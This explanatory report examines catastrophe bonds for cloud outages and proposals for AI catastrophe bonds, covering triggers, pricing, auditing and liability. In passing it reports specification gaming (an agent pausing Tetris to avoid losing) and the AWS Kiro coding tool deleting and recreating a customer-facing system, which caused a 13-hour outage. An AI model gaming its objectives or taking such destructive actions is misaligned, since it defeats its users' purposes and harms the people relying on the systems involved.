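The first two bonds covered certain cloud services in certain parts of the United States. They would pay if an interruption at a named provider lasted more than 24 hours, according to Artemis' *Hannover Re renews Cumulus Re parametric cloud outage cat bond at $35m* (2026). The 2026 bond covers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud in American and European regions, which are clusters of data centres that a provider runs in one area. Each region falls into one of three tiers, based on how much damage an outage there could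 do, and each tier has its own payout formula, according to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026). Artemis understands that the 24-hour waiting period has also changed, but does not have the new figure.

Parametrix, a New York firm that monitors cloud services and arranges insurance against their failure, takes the measurements. Its system continuously records how well each region's services are working. The firm has data on more than 2,600 past outages, according to Araullo, in *Parametrix issues second cat bond to cover aggregated cloud-outage events*.

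The contract has to define when an outage ends. Suppose a region fails at 9 a.m. on Monday, recovers at 5 a.m. on Tuesday, and fails again an hour later for another 20 hours. If the contract treats this as a single outage of 41 hours, a 24-hour trigger pays out. If the hour of normal service ends the first outage, there are two 20-hour outages and neither is long enough for a payout. The contract also has to define a partial failure, since a service may still answer half of its customers' requests. Parametrix grades availability rather than recording a service only as up or down, so the parties also have to agree which grade counts as an interruption.

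The calculation agent for Chile's earthquake bond looked up a magnitude that a public agency had already published. Parametrix designed the trigger for Cumulus Re and modelled the risk, and it also measures outages with its own system and decides whether the bond pays out. Investors in Cumulus Re therefore have less protection against a mistake or a conflict of interest than investors in Chile's bond had, although a firm that sells measurements has a strong reason to protect its reputation. The cloud providers know more about their own outages, but they have a commercial reason to play them down.

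Investors paid about $32.6 million for the 2026 notes, 93 percent of face value, and receive no coupon. If no outage triggers the bond, they will get back $35 million in April 2027, a return of about 7.5 percent. Some of this may be ordinary interest rather than payment for risk. Artemis' deal record gives no expected loss, so the multiple (the payment for risk divided by the expected loss) is unknown.

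The first two bonds paid nothing. Parametrix reports that each of the three big providers had at least one significant outage in an important region in the second half of 2025, so the threshold excluded some significant outages. Hannover Re still bears the claims from any outage that is long enough to trigger its clients' policies but too short to trigger the bond.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to security software from the American firm CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers worldwide. CyberCube estimated the insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, which might make the outage the largest single loss in 20 years of cyber insurance, according to Actuarial Post's *Over USD1bn estimated insured losses from CrowdStrike event*.

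Beazley's bonds were far from paying out. Insurance Insider ILS's *Beazley cyber bond ‘likely’ safe from CrowdStrike loss* (2024) reported that an analyst at the bank Berenberg put Beazley's loss at $80 million to $120 million. The PoleStar Re bonds covered only losses above $500 million. At the middle of these estimates, Beazley bore about a tenth of the industry's loss. If that share held in a larger event, the industry would have to lose nearly $5 billion before PoleStar Re investors lost anything.

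Bond prices did not move in the first days after the outage. Artemis' *CrowdStrike outage* offered two explanations: investors thought the bonds were safe, or dealers had drawn up that Friday's price lists before the market understood what had happened. Prices remained stable afterwards, which favours the first explanation. But the broker Aon said the outage would raise the question of whether such bonds covered accidents as well as attacks. Losses were so far below the threshold that nobody had to settle what the wording meant. An investment manager told Artemis that many investors might still not clearly understand cyber risks and triggers.

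Cumulus Re did not pay either, because it covered failures of the cloud providers' services and the update had crashed customers' machines. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites CrowdStrike as evidence that parametric triggers can fail to match actual losses. The bonds offer only limited support for this, since most had indemnity triggers, and Beazley's paid nothing because its loss was too small. Cumulus Re does show how narrow a parametric trigger can be. A sponsor that relied on it for all its cyber risk would have received nothing from what Beazley's chief executive called the world's largest IT outage.

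The cyber bond market stayed open after the outage. In September 2024, Beazley sold $210 million of PoleStar Re notes with a three-year term, its largest and longest cyber bond at that point.

### Adversaries, short records and shared failures

Sponsors have not found a reliable way to predict what an intelligent adversary will do, so they have mostly written contracts that depend less on such predictions. Golden Goal depended only on whether a final took place, regardless of who had attacked or why. High thresholds also help, because an ordinary criminal gang is unlikely to cost one insurer $500 million.

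An attacker who knew the terms could still try to keep a cloud region down for a twenty-fifth hour to trigger a payout, a risk that storm bonds don't carry. Cumulus Re was sold privately, so outsiders don't know the exact services and thresholds, which makes such an attack harder. The same secrecy prevents researchers from checking whether the trigger is well designed. An attacker would also need a reason to want the payout, which goes to Hannover Re.

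Bonds covering risks with a short historical record usually relied on a scenario model and a short term. Beazley's first bond and all three Cumulus Re bonds lasted no more than about a year, so investors could demand a new price or leave if the risk changed. Golden Goal had an observable trigger but still needed a scenario model, since no terrorist attack had ever stopped a World Cup. Of these bonds, only Cumulus Re has both an observable trigger and thousands of recorded outages from which to estimate the risk. But most of those outages are probably much shorter than the ones it covers, so modellers have to extrapolate to the rare long ones, much as seismologists extrapolate from small earthquakes to large ones. Cloud providers, however, redesign their systems all the time, while faults in the earth's crust change very slowly.

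These bonds exist to cover losses that strike many firms at once. An insurer can absorb a steady flow of separate hacks, so Beazley's bonds pay only when one event causes a very large total loss. Somebody must then decide what counts as one event. If several gangs exploit the same software flaw over two months, an insurer will want to add the claims together, but investors may argue that each gang's attacks are separate. Pool Re's bonds avoid this dispute by adding up losses from all certified attacks in a year. Avalon Re added up three years of losses, but that mixed unrelated accidents and left investors waiting for the slowest claim to settle.

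Existing cyber bonds would cover attacks carried out with AI unless the bonds' private terms exclude them. Beazley (2023) described its first bond as cover for "all perils" above the $300 million threshold, and the published trigger for Cumulus Re depends on the length of an outage rather than its cause. Investors priced each bond for all causes combined, so neither price isolates the risk from AI.

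## Proposals for AI catastrophe bonds in 2025 and 2026

No sponsor appears to have issued a catastrophe bond for AI disasters by early October 2026. In July 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) still listed such bonds among the arrangements that might be needed before anyone could insure the worst AI risks. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen also sees transferring AI risk to capital markets as a future possibility, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*.

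The proposals respond to a shortage of ordinary insurance. Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models, but it pays at most $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. In the same article, the head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of liability cover if anyone sold it. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned in the filing for its planned share sale that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

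Catastrophe bonds for AI data centres would pay if an earthquake or hurricane wrecked the building, but not if a model running there caused a disaster elsewhere. Artemis' *Data centre risk transfer news* describes these bonds as still being discussed and designed in 2026. Lenders are pressing for more cover because a single project can cost tens of billions of dollars, far more than insurers will take on. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* (April 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that insurers were considering bonds of up to $1 billion for one data centre or a group of them, mainly against natural disasters. Those bonds could use the triggers that sponsors have used for wind and earthquakes since the 1990s.

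### A coupon that rises with the risk

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that the companies developing the most capable AI models should sponsor catastrophe bonds. They leave the definition of an AI catastrophe open and expect several kinds of trigger to be tried in early bonds.

The proposed bonds differ from ordinary catastrophe bonds mainly in their variable coupon. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on its score in a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. Developers with safer practices would pay less, much as companies with good credit ratings borrow at lower rates. An industry consortium or a standards authority could compile the index from the work of organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models for dangerous capabilities, and AVERI, which works on auditing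 AI developers. Developers would have to publish measures of their technical and operational risks and give outside auditors access.

The surcharge would float during the bond's term, whereas Chile agreed on a premium for its earthquake bond in advance. A floating surcharge makes sense because AI capabilities are changing quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it would double nine times over a three-year bond, and by the last year investors would be covering models that did not exist when they bought the notes.

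In a voluntary market, though, a developer with a poor score could avoid the surcharge by not issuing a bond, so the companies that most needed the pressure would be the most likely to stay away. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could require developers to carry a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a licence, similar to the liability requirements for nuclear facilities and offshore drilling. Without such a rule, they expect fear of lawsuits to bring developers to the market. In November 2025, seven families sued AI developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide.

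Reti and Weil concede that a disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably also lower the share prices of AI companies, and suggest that investors could hedge by betting against technology stocks. If the bonds did not sell at a plausible price, Reti and Weil would take this as a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. A failed sale could also mean that investors could not estimate the risk, a problem that kept many of them out of Credit Suisse's operational risk bond.

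Reti has a commercial interest in the idea. According to the BlueDot Stories podcast episode *Can Insurance Make AI Systems Safer?*, he runs Exona Lab, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risks. Bonds whose coupons depended on a safety index would increase demand for that work. Weil, a law professor who studies liability for AI, wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy* with 36 others. That paper is less favorable to bonds.

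### Triggers written by the issuer

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose an "AI risk bond" that covers "rogue" behaviour, which they define as a documented departure from an AI system's stated objectives or safety policies that does harm or seriously misleads people. They have today's systems in mind, and one of their examples is specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose, such as the agent that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Another is a sustained run of confident falsehoods where accuracy matters.

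The developer would define its own trigger before selling the bond, choosing the kind of event and the threshold. An accredited auditor would then rate the bond after examining the trigger and the developer's risk management. Investors would not need to understand the technology, because they could compare the yields of bonds with different ratings. If the event occurred, the investors' principal would go directly from escrow to the victims.

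Papyshev and colleagues decline to draw up a standard list of triggers. They argue that if developers cannot foresee everything their systems might do, regulators and scholars cannot either, and that any fixed list would soon be out of date. A developer that has to write its own trigger must at least say what it thinks could go wrong. Investors would discourage definitions that are too vague or too narrow by demanding a higher yield.

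Investors would probably demand a higher return on a bond with a vague trigger, since they could not tell what they were covering. They lose money when a bond pays out, so they have no reason to object to a narrow trigger that almost never pays. In the World Bank's pandemic bond, each extra condition made a payout less likely and the cover cheaper. The harm from a narrow trigger falls on victims, who take no part in the sale. If an auditor gave a bond a lower rating because its trigger was narrow, the rating would warn investors away from notes that were unusually safe for them.

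The actual harms that Papyshev and colleagues describe are also much smaller than the losses catastrophe bonds usually cover. A Brazilian court ordered Google to pay about $4,000 to a man whom its Gemini model had wrongly named as the owner of a betting site. About 12,500 such awards would use up a $50 million bond, the size of the smallest catastrophe bond issued in 2020. Papyshev and colleagues accept that ordinary insurance should handle predictable incidents, and they want bonds for the rare, severe failures that insurers avoid. A chatbot's false statements would count as such a failure only if a single fault hurt thousands of people at about the same time.

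### What an investor would ask for

Papyshev and colleagues back their proposal with a small mathematical model. An investor has one unit of capital and puts all of it either into a safe asset, which returns r, or into the bond. Z stands for the impact of the AI system, with negative values for harm. If Z is at or below a threshold τ, the investor loses everything. Otherwise the bond returns R. The investor believes that Z follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean μ and spread s, so the chance of a payout is

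p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

She values wealth w at 1 − e^(−aw), where a measures how much she dislikes risk. In a competitive market, R settles at the level that makes the bond exactly as attractive as the safe asset:

1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR))

Solving for R gives

R = r + (1/a) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p × e^(ar))]

Suppose that a is 1, the safe asset returns 1.04 and the chance of a payout is 2 percent. Since e^1.04 is about 2.829,

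R = 1.04 + ln(0.98 / 0.9434) = 1.04 + 0.038 = 1.078

An investor indifferent to risk would require a gross return of 1.04 / 0.98, or about 1.061. The bond has to pay 3.8 percentage points above the safe return, of which 2.1 cover the expected loss and 1.7 compensate the investor for bearing risk. The multiple is 1.9, the same as for Class A of the pandemic bond.

That match is a coincidence that depends on setting a to 1. With a at 2, the investor would want 7.7 points above the safe return, and with a at 3, 19.4 points. With a at 4, she would refuse the bond at any price, because the equation has a solution only if p is below e^(−ar), which is 1.6 percent when a is 4. A real fund would put only a small part of its money into one bond, so it would ask for less compensation for a given risk. But it would not know p, and it would want more compensation for that uncertainty.

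The model yields two propositions. The first is that R falls as μ rises, so investors accept a lower return from a developer whose system they expect to do more good. The second is that R rises with s if and only if τ is below μ. So when the expected impact is better than the threshold, investors accept a lower return if they can predict the system's behaviour more closely. Papyshev and colleagues conclude that a developer could cut its costs by disclosing more and making its systems easier to interpret. They set aside the case where μ is below τ, which would make a payout more likely than not, because people would probably ban or boycott such a system. With a at 1, that case could not arise anyway, since no investor would buy a bond with a payout chance above 35 percent.

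The table starts from the 2 percent example, with μ at 0, s at 1 and τ at −3.89, and changes one number at a time.

| Change | Chance of a payout | Return the bond must offer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 1.078 |
| Safer system (μ rises to 0.5) | 1.2% | 1.063 |
| More predictable system (s falls to 0.9) | 1.3% | 1.065 |
| Harder trigger (τ falls to −4.39) | 1.2% | 1.063 |

Making the trigger harder to meet lowers the return by exactly as much as making the AI system safer does, because the formula depends on μ and τ only through the difference between them. Nobody could tell from the price alone which of these a developer had done.

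The second proposition also assumes that disclosure narrows investors' beliefs without changing their mean, μ. A developer that disclosed a serious flaw would lower μ and might have to pay more than if it had kept quiet.

Papyshev and colleagues say they prove that market pricing can discourage reckless development. Their model supports only the first step of that argument, that investors charge more when they think a payout is more likely. It does not include developers' decisions about how much to spend on safety. The paper also describes the reward for safety as cheaper financing, but the principal sits in escrow and the developer cannot spend it. A safer developer instead gets cheaper cover, and how much that matters depends on how much cover it buys.

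### Bonds beside a mutual and a state backstop

Trout and colleagues discuss bonds as one of four ways to cover AI catastrophes too large for ordinary insurers. They see more promise in an industry mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. The leading AI companies would insure one another, as nuclear power companies do through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Because the members would share losses, they would have reason to watch each other's practices and to jointly fund safety research that none would fund alone.

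The third option is a special liability regime. It could make developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of fault, and spread whatever a bankrupt developer could not pay across the rest of the industry. The last option is a state backstop, such as the American scheme for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. Under that scheme, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers losses above that.

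Trout and colleagues expect catastrophe bonds to be an expensive form of cover because they must be fully collateralized. They note that bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of the cover in the cyber market. Reti and Weil's upper estimate for a first round of AI bonds is $500 million, which is about the size of the bottom layer of the nuclear scheme.

Papyshev and colleagues reply that a bond's collateral is safe even when insurers fail, and that pooling risks saves an insurer little capital when AI failures are rare and severe. The concentration of the AI industry supports the point about pooling. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers, so a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once. An insurer would need nearly as much capital for those claims as a bond would.

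Trout and colleagues also doubt that bond prices would reveal much about the danger of AI. Developers know far more about their systems than investors do, and someone must still assess the risk before a bond can go on sale. They conclude that bonds cannot replace safety standards, underwriting and audits.

That conclusion suits the lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where four of the 37 authors work. A post from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author also works for AIUC, describes it as one of several start-ups competing to help insurers price AI risk and to provide AI cover. If developers could go straight to investors, they might need such firms less. But both bond proposals also rely on outside assessors, so the argument does not depend on AIUC's interests. The other authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, the insurer QBE and the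 broker Aon, and the report says that listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

### Whether a bond would make developers more careful

Chile's earthquake bond largely avoided moral hazard, but an AI developer decides how to train, test and release the system that might trigger a payout. If the payout also covered claims that the developer would otherwise have to pay, the developer would have less reason to be careful.

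A coupon that tracks the risk can make up for this. Suppose a developer would owe $1 billion after a disaster that has a 2 percent chance each year, and a safety measure would cut that chance to 1 percent. The developer could sponsor a bond covering $400 million of the loss, at a multiple of 3. The table shows what the safety measure would save the developer each year on average.

| Arrangement | Lower expected loss | Lower coupon | Total saving per year |
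|---|---|---|---|
| No bond | $10 million | – | $10 million |
| Bond with a fixed coupon | $6 million | Nothing | $6 million |
| Bond whose coupon reflects a third of the improvement | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| Bond whose coupon reflects all of it | $6 million | $12 million | $18 million |

With a fixed coupon, the developer would reject a safety measure costing $8 million a year that it would have paid for without the bond. If the coupon fully tracked the risk, the developer would spend up to $18 million a year on that measure. At a multiple of 3, investors charge three dollars for each dollar of expected loss, so the index has to reflect only a third of a real improvement in safety for the developer to be as careful as it would be without the bond.

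The example favors the bond by assuming that the coupon halves when the risk does. Multiples tend to be higher on bonds with a very small expected loss, such as Credit Suisse's. Investors also charge for uncertainty about the risk, and that part of the coupon may not fall when a developer becomes safer.

The sums in the AI proposals are also small. Reti and Weil imagine a premium of about $10 million a year for each leading developer, and say that these companies already spend hundreds of millions on safety and compliance. A surcharge that raised or lowered that premium by half would hardly affect whether a developer delayed a major model. Either the cover or the surcharge would have to be many times larger to influence that decision.

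In a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, however, the bond does not reduce its motive to take care. Suppose the damage is $50 billion, the developer has $20 billion and its bond pays $1 billion. The developer loses everything with or without the bond. The victims get $21 billion instead of $20 billion, and the coupon puts a price on the risk every year before any disaster happens. But a developer that would be bankrupt either way gains nothing from buying the cover, so it would do so only if a regulator, a lender or a large customer insisted.

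#### Who checks the developer

All this assumes that the score reflects how safe the developer actually is. If an auditor mainly checked documents and procedures, a developer could lower its coupon by writing better documents. Papyshev and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor cannot predict what an AI system will do. In their design, the auditor certifies only that the developer uses the best available practices for understanding and managing the system's risks.

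The issuer would pay for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Papyshev and colleagues compare the problem with that of credit rating agencies and offer several remedies. A neutral body could assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool, so that developers could not choose a lenient one. Auditors could be barred from selling advice to the companies they rate. An oversight board could review a random sample of reports and penalise auditors for bias or incompetence.

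Those rules would make favouritism harder, but they would not show whether the ratings were right. Storm forecasters find out within days if they were wrong. If an auditor rates the yearly chance of an AI disaster at 2 percent, the chance of ten years without one is 82 percent if the auditor is right and 66 percent if the true yearly figure is 4 percent. Ten disaster-free years would provide little evidence about which auditors deserved trust, so reviewers would have to judge their methods instead of their results.

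#### Uncertain liability

An AI developer's incentives to take precautions and buy coverage depend on what it would owe after a disaster, and liability law is unsettled. Papyshev and colleagues explain that a claimant must often prove negligence or a product defect, which is hard when nobody can explain why the system acted as it did. The European Union abandoned a proposed directive that would have eased the burden of proof. In the United States, the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the Capitol riot. They settled in August 2025, and he became a consultant to the company as part of the settlement.

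AI risk bonds would pay victims without a lawsuit, but that benefit to victims does not give a developer that expects to win in court a reason to pay for the bond.

Unclear liability also undermines the disclosure both proposals rely on. Trout and colleagues say there is evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress investigation findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. A developer that published its weaknesses for a safety index would give future claimants the same kind of proof, so it might prefer to pay the surcharge.

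#### What insurers do that investors do not

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurance reduces harm overall, despite making policyholders less careful. He works for AIUC, though he states that the company did not fund the paper. He finds that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from rare catastrophes that hurt people other than the insured company's customers, because market pressure does little to prevent them and managers tend to ignore them. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm, while cover for frequent, minor pollution had at best a weak benefit and sometimes made things worse.

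How much of that potential an insurer achieves depends on what it does after selling the policy. Trout finds that specialised insurers and mutuals do best. For example, American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear power industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on the findings. Trout also finds that clear and strict liability helps, because when a company must pay regardless of fault, its insurer gains less from contesting liability and more from preventing accidents.

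An AI catastrophe bond would meet some of these conditions. It would cover rare events at a few large companies, and outsiders would bear the loss. The last point matters to Trout, who expects the biggest technology companies to meet any insurance requirement through captives if the law lets them. A captive is an insurer that covers only the company that owns it, so it puts no outside pressure on that company.

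But bond investors do not inspect anything. A fund that held 2 percent of a bond and paid for an inspection would bear the full cost and get 2 percent of the benefit. A diversified fund also has less reason to inspect because a single payout would not ruin it, as it might a specialised insurer. Investors would rely on the index or the auditor and look at the yield.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that even insurers could do this work for AI, because insurers have struggled to price the security of individual companies. Trout replies that a government agency would face the same difficulty, and that insurers can require specific precautions without pricing them exactly, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. He adds that even crude pricing helps, because premiums that rise with the scale of a company's operations and depend on the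 sectors it serves discourage it from deploying risky systems too widely, even if they don't reward careful engineering.

The argument about crude prices also applies to bonds, since a coupon could rise with a developer's scale as easily as an insurance premium could. Required precautions are harder to apply to bonds because a bond's terms are fixed at the sale. Investors could add a requirement for a newly discovered danger only when the developer sold another bond. Bonds that last a year or less, like the Cumulus Re cloud outage bonds, would shorten the wait.

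Trout recommends legally requiring the few leading developers to each carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would not let captive insurers provide it. He expects ordinary insurers to be unwilling to cover much more than $500 million, and wants governments to encourage the AI companies to form a mutual by threatening to make insurers create a pool that would charge the companies more. The mutual could sponsor a catastrophe bond, as hurricane insurers do for their largest losses. Because it would pay the first claims from its own capital, it would lose money before the bond's investors did, so they could rely on its inspections of its members.

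## Triggers that measure the damage done in an AI disaster

In the two bond proposals, Papyshev and colleagues leave the choice of trigger to each developer, and Reti and Weil expect the market to try several. The obvious candidates follow storm and earthquake bonds in measuring something in the physical world, such as how long a service was down, how many homes lost power or how many people died.

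One reader of AI Frontiers, the magazine that published Reti and Weil's proposal, objected that the catastrophes people worry about would leave "no courts, no measurement, no industry". A bond would indeed be useless after a disaster like that. But an AI disaster could do large-scale harm while courts, markets and payment systems kept working, and a payout would then still help. (A damage trigger would not pay if an AI system escaped its developer's control but broke nothing.)

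The history of earlier bonds suggests five tests for a damage measure:

- An independent party takes the measurement.
- The figure is available within days.
- The sponsor has little power to change it.
- It rises and falls with the loss that the payout has to cover.
- It makes clear whether AI was a cause.

A trigger based on a hurricane's central pressure does well on most of these tests, and no one has to establish what caused the hurricane. Cause is the hardest of the five tests for an AI disaster trigger to pass.

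### Hours of outage

Hours of downtime are the obvious measure of a failure at a cloud or AI model provider. Parametrix, which measures outages for the Cumulus Re bonds, also sells ordinary outage insurance. That insurance has a one-hour waiting period, compared with the 12 hours or more common in standard policies, according to the American Academy of Actuaries. A Microsoft Azure failure of 2 hours and 24 minutes was long enough to trigger it. Parametrix promised to pay within weeks of customers confirming their losses, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cloud insurer Parametrix says claims ‘triggered’ after MS Azure outage*.

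Outage data arrive within minutes, but the parties still have to agree on what counts as an hour of outage. On 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) reported a fault at 12:11 a.m. Pacific time and said everything was normal again at 3:01 p.m., almost 15 hours later. According to Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025), Parametrix put the period of complete failure at about two and a half hours, after which conditions improved greatly for more than half of the users in the region. A bond with a 12-hour threshold would have paid out if it used Amazon's duration, but not if it used Parametrix's. Cumulus Re deals with this by setting a severity threshold for each service as well as a minimum duration.

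An AI model can also be unavailable when nothing has failed. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July, so a monitor that tested it by name would have recorded a 19-day outage. A contract therefore has to specify whether an outage caused by a government order counts, and whether a provider is "down" when only its newest model is unavailable.

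The episode also shows how easily a developer can switch off its own product. Investors would be wary of an outage bond sponsored by a developer, because the developer could at least choose how quickly to restore service. An insurer whose policyholders depend on the models would be a better sponsor, because it cannot turn the models off or on.

The length of an outage is only a moderate guide to the loss it causes. A customer that can switch to a competing model may lose a few minutes, while one that relies entirely on a single provider loses the whole day. The loss also depends on when the outage happens, and a ten-hour outage on a Sunday night costs most companies less than a three-hour outage on a Monday morning.

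### Customer-hours without electricity

For an attack on a power grid, the natural unit is the customer-hour, one customer without electricity for one hour. The total is the number of customers cut off in each period, multiplied by the length of the period and added up:

C = Σ n(t) × Δt

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's EAGLE-I system reads US utilities' public outage maps every 15 minutes and records how many customers in each county have no power. The live feed is for emergency officials, so a bond's calculation agent would need either permission to use it or a commercial equivalent such as PowerOutage.us. Utilities must also tell the Department of Energy within an hour if an attack interrupts the power system. The figures would therefore be ready long before the agent needed them.

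The outage counts are only partly independent, because they come from the utilities. A utility that sponsored the bond would both supply the data and control the pace of repairs. An attacker who got deep enough into a utility's systems to cut the power might also take down its outage map, leaving gaps in the record during the worst hours. The contract would need a rule for such gaps, such as using a county's last reported figure until a new one appears.

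Blackouts with the same number of customer-hours can do very different amounts of damage. A blackout of 6 million customers for 4 hours and one of 500,000 customers for 48 hours both total 24 million customer-hours. The short blackout is mostly a nuisance, but in the long one food spoils, and hospitals and water pumps may run out of fuel for their generators. A contract could track damage more closely by ignoring the first 12 hours of a county's blackout. This would still be approximate, because the county figures don't show whether the same households were without power throughout.

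Storms are a bigger problem, since a large hurricane can cause more customer-hours of lost power than most attacks would. The parties could exclude outages in any county while it was under an official storm warning, using the warnings an independent agency already records. This would remove most weather-related outages, but it would not distinguish an attack from a transformer failure, or an attack that used AI from one that didn't.

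Drawing a finer distinction can require an investigation, as it does under European rules. The EU DSO Entity, the body for Europe's electricity distribution companies, describes a scale for deciding which incidents count as reportable cyberattacks in *Supporting document CACS methodology* (2025). The criteria include severity and potential impact, which a utility can estimate quickly, and root cause, which somebody has to investigate.

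### Confirmed deaths

An attacker who used AI to help design a pathogen could cause an epidemic, and the obvious measure of the damage is the number of confirmed deaths in the WHO's reports. Under international rules, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency, but deaths take much longer to appear in those reports. A patient may be ill for weeks before dying, a laboratory has to confirm the infection, and officials have to pass on the record. In the United States, a death can take up to eight weeks to reach the national statistics.

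In a fast epidemic, a short delay hides a great deal. If deaths double every week and the official count runs three weeks behind, then on the day it reaches 250 the true figure is

250 × 2³ = 2,000

A trigger based only on a death count would avoid the 12-week wait and the growth test that delayed the pandemic bond's payout, though counting the deaths would still take time. The designers could partly compensate by setting a low threshold, such as 50 deaths, but many ordinary outbreaks would then reach it.

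A death count is also a poor measure of financial loss, because two countries with the same number of deaths may close their businesses for very different lengths of time. This matters less if the payout is meant to fund the response rather than to compensate for losses, since more deaths usually mean that a country needs more vaccines, staff and hospital beds.

The count also doesn't show where a pathogen came from. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin of COVID-19 more than six years after it appeared. If a pathogen were engineered, they would have to establish that somebody made it and then that an AI system gave real help. The evidence of that help might be in the chat logs of a person nobody has identified.

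### An index of insurers' losses

An industry loss index for cyber risk already exists in the United States. PERILS, a Zurich firm that estimates insurers' losses from disasters, runs it with CyberAcuView, a data-sharing company that cyber insurers set up. According to PERILS, the index covers events that affect multiple insurers and policyholders and cost the industry over $500 million. PERILS (2024) reported that Swiss Re used the index for what Swiss Re called the first cyber catastrophe bond of its type.

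The index tracks an insurer's losses more closely than hours or deaths do, and no single AI developer could influence it much. However, PERILS can take up to six months after an event ends to publish its first estimate, which it then updates quarterly for up to three years. A total that starts at $480 million could pass a $500 million trigger two years later, so the contract must specify which estimate counts.

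Few events have been large enough to test the Perils and CyberAcuView index. When it started in 2023, no cyber event had passed $500 million since CyberAcuView began collecting data in 2019, though the NotPetya attack of 2017 would have, according to Insurance Insider's *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index*. A competing index from the data firm Verisk has a lower threshold of $250 million and also counts claims under policies that never mention cyber risk, known as "silent" cover.

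The index originally covered only deliberate attacks. PERILS (2024) extended it to accidents from 1 October 2024, so it did not cover the CrowdStrike outage ten weeks earlier, which may have cost insurers more than $500 million. The change removed one question about cause, namely whether somebody meant to do harm.

Trout and colleagues report that most insurance for AI agents today is silent cover, under cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention AI, and that insurers have begun to exclude it. The PERILS index counts only losses under policies that explicitly cover cyber risk, so it would miss much of the loss from an AI disaster. If the exclusions spread, any index of insured losses could stay low after a terrible event because the losses were uninsured. Total losses can also far exceed direct ones. Trout and colleagues put the total loss from the attacks of 11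 September 2001 at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $42 billion for destroyed property and $14 billion for loss of life.

Reti and Weil suggest an index of losses that insurers attribute to AI, but nobody appears to publish one. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents, modeled on CyberAcuView. That database might eventually supply the index, but somebody would still have to decide which losses to include. Reti and Weil also warn that an industry-wide index weakens each developer's reason to be careful, because one company's failure counts equally against that company and its competitors.

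| Test | Hours of outage | Customer-hours without power | Confirmed deaths | Industry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | Yes, by a monitoring firm | In part, since utilities supply the counts | In part, since governments supply the counts | Yes, from insurers' reports |
| Available within days | Yes | Yes | No, often weeks | No, up to six months |
| Hard for the sponsor to influence | Yes, unless it runs the service | Yes, unless it is a utility | Yes, unless it is a government | Yes |
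| Close to the loss | Moderately | Moderately | For the response, but not for economic loss | For insurers, if their policies cover AI |
| Clear about cause | No | No | No | No |

### Disputes over whether AI was the cause

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The damage was small because the outage affected only a cost-tracking tool in one region in mainland China.

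Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. It said an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The OECD's incident monitor nevertheless lists the outage as an AI incident, and its AI-generated summary, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), calls the tool's autonomous actions central to it. A similar dispute followed over failures of Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that its own systems had let an engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

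Both sides could be right about the Kiro outage, because an AI system took the step that started it and better access controls would have stopped it. A contract covering outages "in which an AI system took the initiating action" would have paid if the outage was big enough. One covering outages "due to a malfunction of an AI system" would have led to a lawsuit, because on Amazon's account only the permissions had malfunctioned.

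Larger disasters would involve more people and systems. Another reader of AI Frontiers asked what would happen if a human helped an AI system, whether tricked or willing, or if systems from several developers worked together. The reader also raised the case of a person who releases a biological weapon that AI helped them obtain. In each case, a person or another AI system would also have contributed to the disaster.

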